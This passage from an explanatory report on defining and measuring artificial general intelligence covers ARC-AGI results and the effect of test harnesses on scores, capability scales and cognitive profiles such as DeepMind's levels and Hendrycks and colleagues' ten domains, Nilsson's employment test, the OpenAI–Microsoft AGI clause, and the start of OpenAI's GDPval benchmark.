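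ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, often by combining several in one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles. The contest limited computing power, and the winning entry cost about 20 cents a puzzle to run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25% in the 2026 contest, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the final grand prize.

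ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple games. At each step the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, together with a list of permitted actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to experiment to find out what the shapes are, what each action does and how to win. Chollet had listed the lack of such interaction among the weaknesses of his original test.

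The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that median. Players gain experience of a game by taking actions, so this score is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier count of correct grids.

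The table shows how quickly the scores rose. The 2025 row comes from The Decoder and is no longer current. The other rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | 68% | 16% | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
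| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The models' improvement over the summer explains only part of the jump from 7.8% to 99.95%, because ARC Prize also changed the test conditions.

### What the model could remember

A language model takes a test through other software, called a *harness*, which sends it the grid, carries out its moves and controls which tools and memory it has. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the two problems. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past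 moves and some short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In the same month, Zeng and colleagues used a harness that made models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reported a score of about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, after using the stronger model to rerun the games that went badly and keeping the better result for each.

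Chollet had already objected to this kind of help when ARC-AGI-3 came out. According to The Decoder, he argued that a general intelligence should be able to solve any new task independently. If ordinary people can learn the games without instructions, he sees no reason for AGI to need specially written prompts. The objection is strong against Zeng and colleagues' harness, which told the models how to investigate a game, because the test was partly meant to measure whether they could work that out themselves. It is weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which let a model remember its own thoughts but contain no advice about games.

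ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. Both results are for *semi-private* games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

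The standard harness gave Astra some memory by letting it write notes and carry them forward. In one game, it developed a shorthand for the lengths of moving parts, the positions of the controls and the order in which to use them. But with this harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed, and fell to 17.5% at the "low" setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. This suggests that with the standard harness, Astra used much of its reasoning to recover conclusions it had already reached.

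With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. The human players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had tested without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

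The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an "AGI era" based on the 99.9% figure. OpenAI should have given the lower figure equal prominence, but the headline goes too far, because both the model and its memory mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, though on different games, and Astra also did far better than Sol with the official harness.

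The 62.7% figure is the one to use for comparing companies' models, because they all get the same simple interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do with the memory its makers designed for it. This is probably the fairer comparison with people, since the human players could remember earlier moves and would also have played worse if they remembered only what was on a notepad.

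Later scores also varied widely with the harness. By December 2026, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, so which company had the top-scoring model depended on the harness.

### A solved test

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Unlike a business or a laboratory, each game is small, has a definite goal, and always responds the same way to the same action in the same situation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) but predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

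Chollet had made the same reservation about his original test. He hoped that a program able to solve ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and recalled the researchers who had expected chess to lead to general abilities. He also wanted studies of how well ARC scores predict success at other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Chollet could reply that the model gained its mathematical skill through training, but the result still shows that a system with a low score on the games can do remarkable work elsewhere.

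Another complaint is that ARC became one more leaderboard. In December 2025, the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by building its own software around GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described this as part of a familiar pattern in which companies optimize for a test once it becomes famous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the ARC tests may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The contests provide some support for both criticisms. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.2% and 75.6% on the public leaderboards for the two tests, and attributes this to many separate improvements in design, training and computing. This is good engineering, but it resembles the work that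 earlier generations put into chess programs.

Keeping the puzzles hidden prevents models from memorising the answers, but a company can still train its models on thousands of similar puzzles. In Chollet's terms, the company would be "buying" skill. His formula would count this practice against the model, but ARC scores do not. Even ARC-AGI-3, which counts every move in a game, does not measure what the model learned before the game began.

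Equal scores can therefore come from very different amounts of training. In 2025 Grok 4, which learned from an enormous amount of text, scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2 to $4 a puzzle. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that gets 13.3% on the public puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. It has some core knowledge built in and searches for short programs that explain the examples. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. Neither system could hold a conversation, and both score far below the leading models of 2026. But a researcher who takes Chollet's definition seriously might learn more from them than from a one-point gain in the top score.

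Chollet responds to solved tests by making new ones. In 2024 he proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't depend on a single test, so a company can't meet it by preparing for last year's puzzles. But the tests are lasting less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if one accepts the adapter score. After Astra's result, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet thought progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and had brought forward his forecast for AGI.

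Under his criterion, one good counterexample shows that AGI has not arrived, but a failure to find one may only mean that test designers have run out of ideas. The criterion also gives great importance to whatever machines happen to find difficult, so a system that could do every office job but could not follow a simple visual joke would not qualify. It is unclear whether ARC Prize will keep to tasks that are easy for people. ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas instead of applying existing ones, which most people also find hard.

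## Levels and profiles of general intelligence

Chollet's criterion for AGI is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't measure partial progress. Other researchers have tried to replace such yes-or-no goals with a scale, or with a profile that records a system's strengths and weaknesses separately. Shane Legg co-wrote one proposal of each kind at Google DeepMind.

### Levels of performance

The scale came first, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The scale has two axes, performance, with six levels, and generality, with two values. A system is narrow if it does a clearly defined set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table shows how the paper classified some existing systems in September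 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator | Online workers paid to do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
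| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the levels are harder to reach than their names suggest. If one adult in fifty can program, the median programmer is better at programming than 99% of all adults. A Competent AGI would have to match the median programmer, the median accountant and the median translator at most of their mental tasks.

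A system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, not its best ones. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They also noted that users may not get a system's best performance. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users struggled to write good instructions for it.

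Morris and colleagues based the scale on six principles drawn from nine earlier definitions. AGI should depend on what a system can do, not on how it does it, so consciousness isn't required. It should involve both generality and performance. A system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, while physical skills add to its generality but aren't necessary. A system that has demonstrated its abilities doesn't have to be in use to qualify, since laws or ethical concerns may prevent its use. Tests should consist of tasks that people value in real life, even if other tasks are easier to score. Finally, a definition should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

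The last principle lets people who define AGI differently use the same chart, because they can agree about a system's level and disagree only about which level counts as AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the textbook, argued that language models were already AGI because they were so general. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging AGI and several older ones at Competent. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional.

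The scale is much vaguer about generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scale has nothing between narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. A bigger difficulty is that Morris and colleagues provide no list of tasks or pass mark. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80% but not if it is 90%. If the examiners then add 20 tasks that it can't do, the same system scores 71% and fails at either pass mark.

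Morris and colleagues answer that no list could contain everything a general intelligence can do, so testers should keep adding tasks. They expect the right pass mark to be very high but below 100%, because people are inconsistent too. This is reasonable, but it postpones the decision that every rating above the lowest depends on. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts the scale among definitions that start from a seemingly neutral aim, in this case a common language for measurement, without stating what AGI should be for. Whoever chooses the tasks that "people value" still has to face that question, because people value different things.

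### Stages by role

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale that ranks AI systems by the role they can fill. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five stages: chatbots, which can converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organisations, which can do the work of an organisation. Quartz adds that a reasoner should solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an agent should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI thought it was then at the first stage and close to the second.

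Roles are easy to picture, and an investor probably learns more from hearing that a system can work alone for several days than from a percentile. But a system need not pass through the stages in order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was helping scientists before ChatGPT existed, and it cannot converse. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 OpenAI had used AI to construct a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and to find and draft fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These results are innovation by any ordinary standard, but they don't show whether the same system could run an office for a week.

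The stages also combine what a system can do with how independently it acts. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, because people may prefer to use even a very capable system only as a consultant.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, since no stage had that name and building AGI safely was the company's founding mission. The last stage, AI that can do the work of an organisation, is beyond human level because no individual can do that work. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

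### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they take their list of tasks from psychology, using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has influenced the design of almost all major intelligence tests since the late 1990s.

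The theory comes from a century of *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. For example, people who know many unusual words also tend to know many facts about history, so psychologists treat both as signs of a broad ability, acquired knowledge. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a list in order. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, and the top layer is *g*, the general factor, which is echoed in the name AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, taken from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the bodily ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and made ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total and consists of several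 narrower tests.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
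| Working memory | Put some made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
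| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this weakness to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each conversation. They considered it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, and in 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

The totals are less exact than they look. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model on them and mark the answers, so two examiners may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no scores for actual people. A score of 100% requires mastery of all ten domains, which they admit is more than having a degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. A reader who takes 57% to mean "slightly more than half a person" may therefore be assuming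 too high a score for a person.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two results. Newer models have largely overcome at least one of GPT-5's weaknesses. GPT-5 lost half its marks for induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, but its successors have solved the ARC-AGI grids, which test that ability.

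### Comparing profiles with people's

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., March 2026) starts from the lack of human scores. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others.

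Examiners would first give a system private tests of each faculty. They would then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The system's profile would show the percentage of these adults it outperformed in each faculty.

Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. They are related, so the real share must be larger, but a system that did so would still be more evenly capable than most people. Burnell and colleagues want further checks even on a system that reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

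The framework did not include profiles of real models, because there were hardly any good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build such tests. In August, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) used a different method to estimate eight abilities of several current systems. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but all the profiles were similar in shape. The systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition. Their weakest abilities included planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight), which human infants acquire.

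Researchers call such uneven profiles *jagged*. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues proposed a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide the result by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. They limit the answer to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate.

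Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 13.2 out of 15 in an American mathematics contest. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so the model was (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the ARC-AGI-1 grids it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which put it 1.02 standard deviations below. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these standardized scores, here 1.50. A model that was equally far above the human average on every test, or equally far below it, would have an index of zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both tests and more evenly, at 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the grids, which gives an index of 0.91.

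Morris, Altman and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since two tasks are far too few. The index also depends heavily on the comparison group, and people who enter a mathematics contest are unusually good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the upper limit of 3, and its index would have risen from 1.50 to 2.01.

### Two systems with the same average

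Suppose one system scores 60% in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, while another scores 100% in six and 0% in four. Both have an ordinary average of 60%, because high scores make up for low ones. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, the first system still gets 60%, but the second gets 0% because a single zero makes the product zero.

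Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers a whole family of averages:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) ÷ *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. If *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further, the result moves towards the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (its total in the first version of the definition) to 24%.

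These stricter averages are sensitive to how one treats a zero. GPT-5 scored 0% for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be 0%, but Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number to avoid this and reports 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. Memory tests probably can't distinguish between scores this close to zero. The stricter averages can also show much more progress than the ordinary one. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean, calculated without any replacement, would rise from 0% to about 55%.

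The best summary depends on what people want the system for. An employer who wants to replace a secretary needs a system that remembers yesterday's instructions, however well it writes letters. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be badly impaired. The geometric mean is therefore a better guide to replacement than the ordinary average, but it doesn't show whether a system can do a particular job. Neither of the two imaginary systems can do a job that requires 70% in every domain. The second can do a job that requires only the six domains in which it is perfect, but the first may not be able to. The employer should compare the system's score in each ability the job needs with the level the job requires.

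Morris, Altman and colleagues come close to this when they say that a system's weakest abilities set its AGI level. That is stricter than the 2023 scale, on which a system could do badly at a minority of tasks and keep its level. They also suggest that systems with uneven abilities will tend to complement workers, who can do what the machine can't, while systems with more even abilities may have little effect until they become cheap enough to replace people quickly. They have not tested this hypothesis.

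The ranking is reversed when the systems are used as assistants. A person who scores 70% in every domain, and can choose which domains to hand over, gets no help from the first system because she is better than it at everything. The second system has a geometric mean of zero, but she can hand over the six domains where it is perfect and do the other four herself, which raises her average to 88%. *On Jaggedness* makes a similar distinction between kinds of task. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as with a single correct proof, and worst-case performance matters more when one mistake could do irreversible harm.

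But the woman gets 88% only if she knows where the system is weak. If she hands everything over to it, she gets 60%, which is worse than working alone. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that real users may also struggle to benefit from a model with an excellent average if they cannot predict its mistakes. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Someone choosing an assistant therefore needs its profile of strengths and weaknesses more than any average.

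### Human tests in machines

A profile is useful only if its tests measure what their names suggest, a property psychologists call *construct validity*. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a fair test of working memory in people because they have to hold the digits in their heads. A language model usually has access to the whole list in its input while it answers, so a perfect score may not reflect working memory. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests might not be valid for machines.

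The division into ten domains is open to the same doubt, because it is based on how people's scores vary together. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in visual reasoning, which would be very odd in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many abilities of AI systems improved together as developers used more computing power in training. Machines may therefore have something like a general factor too, but the studies don't show that their abilities divide into the same ten groups.

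Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using fresh ones, and Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats. These precautions help against memorised answers, but a model asked to recall a fresh list of digits still has the list in its input. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how well each faculty predicts success in practical work. Until they do, failures are probably more informative than successes, because a machine that cannot recall yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, whatever psychologists would call it.

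The equal weights are easier to criticise but matter less. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, whereas the tests, weights and pass mark were chosen for this purpose. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, giving GPT-5 the average of its two scores, its total would have been 61% instead of 57%. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Leaving it out would have given GPT-5 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to reward breadth. Whatever the weights, a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%, so the weights affect how far away AGI seems but not whether a system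 has reached it.

Researchers disagree more sharply about tools. A model that can take in very long texts can reread a week of messages instead of remembering them, and a model with a search engine can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. In their view, rereading takes a lot of computation and eventually fails when a task depends on weeks of experience.

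Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They accept that this makes the same model seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, as the ARC-AGI-3 results also illustrate. They also admit that a history test taken with a search engine no longer measures memory.

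Both approaches are useful. An employer mostly cares whether the accounts are right, not whether the system remembered last month's figures or looked them up. But an engineer who wants to know why the system keeps repeating a mistake that somebody corrected last week has to test its memory without the notes.

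## Doing paid work: the definition companies adopted

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an *employment test*. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI later defined AGI in similar terms, and for several years its contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

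### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample, which the Foresight Institute reproduces, includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that machines would never do all these jobs, and asked in reply what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

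The manual jobs make the test much harder. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) charted AI's progress by the age of the person it resembled. AI resembled a forty-year-old diagnostician in 1970 and a twenty-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005. For a ten-year-old, he put two question marks in place of a date. Researchers had found it easier to program a specialist's knowledge than the abilities of an ordinary child.

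MIRI's *What is AGI?* points out that Nilsson modified the test within the article. He first asked whether machines could do people's jobs, and later made clear that it would be enough to show that people had the capability to automate the jobs, even if they didn't do so. One reason was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change also stops employers' preferences from deciding the result. A shop may keep its cashiers because customers like them, or replace them with a worse machine because it is cheap, and neither decision shows how well a machine can do the work. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list, such as the written and driving tests for American lorry drivers.

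Nilsson wanted engineers to pass the test by building "general-purpose, educable systems" (quoted by Adams and colleagues) rather than thousands of special-purpose ones. People could teach such a system to do any of the jobs, and it would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn. But the score doesn't depend on which approach engineers take. A separate program for each job would earn the same fraction as one machine that had learned them all, even though the programs could not take on a new occupation.

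### Which fraction?

"The fraction of jobs" can mean several things. Suppose an economy has 60 cashiers earning $30,000 a year each, 30 programmers earning $100,000 and 10 surgeons earning $300,000. Total pay is $7.8 million.

| | Share of occupations | Share of jobs | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 33% | 60% | 23% |
| Programmers | 33% | 30% | 38% |
| Surgeons | 33% | 10% | 38% |

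A machine that replaces the programmers automates 33% of occupations, 30% of jobs and 38% of pay, so the choice of measure makes little difference. The choice matters much more for cashiers, who hold most of the jobs but earn less than a quarter of the pay. A machine that replaces both the programmers and the surgeons automates 77% of the pay but only 40% of the jobs. Whether it does "most" of the work therefore depends on whether work is measured by pay or by jobs.

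Pay is probably the natural measure of economic value, but automation changes pay. Suppose that after the machine replaces the programmers, competition drives the price of each programmer's yearly output down from $100,000 to $1,000. All the programming now costs $30,000, out of $4.83 million spent on work across the economy. The machine's share of that spending has fallen from 38% to 0.6%, though it does the same programming as before. Measured at current prices, machines could keep taking over valuable work without ever doing most of it. Economists handle this kind of problem by using prices from a fixed base year, but somebody has to choose that year.

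Jobs also consist of many tasks. If a programmer spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest finding out what her colleagues need, a machine that writes all the code does 40% of her work but cannot do her whole job. Nilsson's fraction would not change, although her employer might need fewer programmers.

### From a mission to a contract

DeepMind, the first well-known company to pursue general intelligence, did not define it by the work it could do. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, and it described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, it wrote of "human-level AI", did not mention AGI by name, and promised research free from any need to make money.

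OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is less demanding than Nilsson's test because it requires most of the work rather than all of it, but more demanding because the systems must outperform people, whereas Nilsson wanted only acceptable work. The systems must also work with little supervision. The definition leaves out Nilsson's preference for machines that can learn new jobs, and the plural "systems" seems to allow a collection of specialised ones.

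This definition made sense for an organisation worried about who would benefit from AI. If machines do most of the paid work, their owners could receive most of the income, and OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid unduly concentrating power. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. To keep this second promise, OpenAI would need some idea of what "close to AGI" meant.

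OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required a more precise definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft, which had by then invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

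In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this condition was added to the requirement to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

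Profit is easier to measure than valuable work, but it is a poor sign of general ability. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody concluded that its search engine was AGI. Conversely, if three companies built equally good machines that could do every job, competition might push prices down so far that none of them made much money. The reported wording is also hard to apply because it refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, which investors would have to estimate, rather than to past profits, which they can read in the accounts.

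In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived. The panel thus had less to decide than OpenAI once had. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts the revenue share at 20%. On hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $10 billion, so the two companies would have had strong financial reasons to disagree about whether a model was AGI.

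OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of those reasons on 27 April 2026. Under the amended agreement, which Microsoft published, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Two months earlier, the companies had said that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged.

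In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, probably marked the start of AGI as its charter defines it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Under the published April terms, OpenAI owed Microsoft the same share of its revenue whether or not it had reached AGI.

Other companies have adopted the vocabulary more slowly than their executives' speeches suggest. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found that 29 companies had used AGI-related language in filings to the American financial regulator since January 2023, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Of 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used AGI-related language there,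 referring to superintelligence.

### Giving machines the work

In October 2025, OpenAI attempted to test models directly on economically valuable work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of America's gross domestic product (GDP). Within these sectors, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mainly on computers. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important or frequent tasks weighted more heavily. People in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

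Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide presentation or an engineering design. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They usually spent more than an hour on each comparison.

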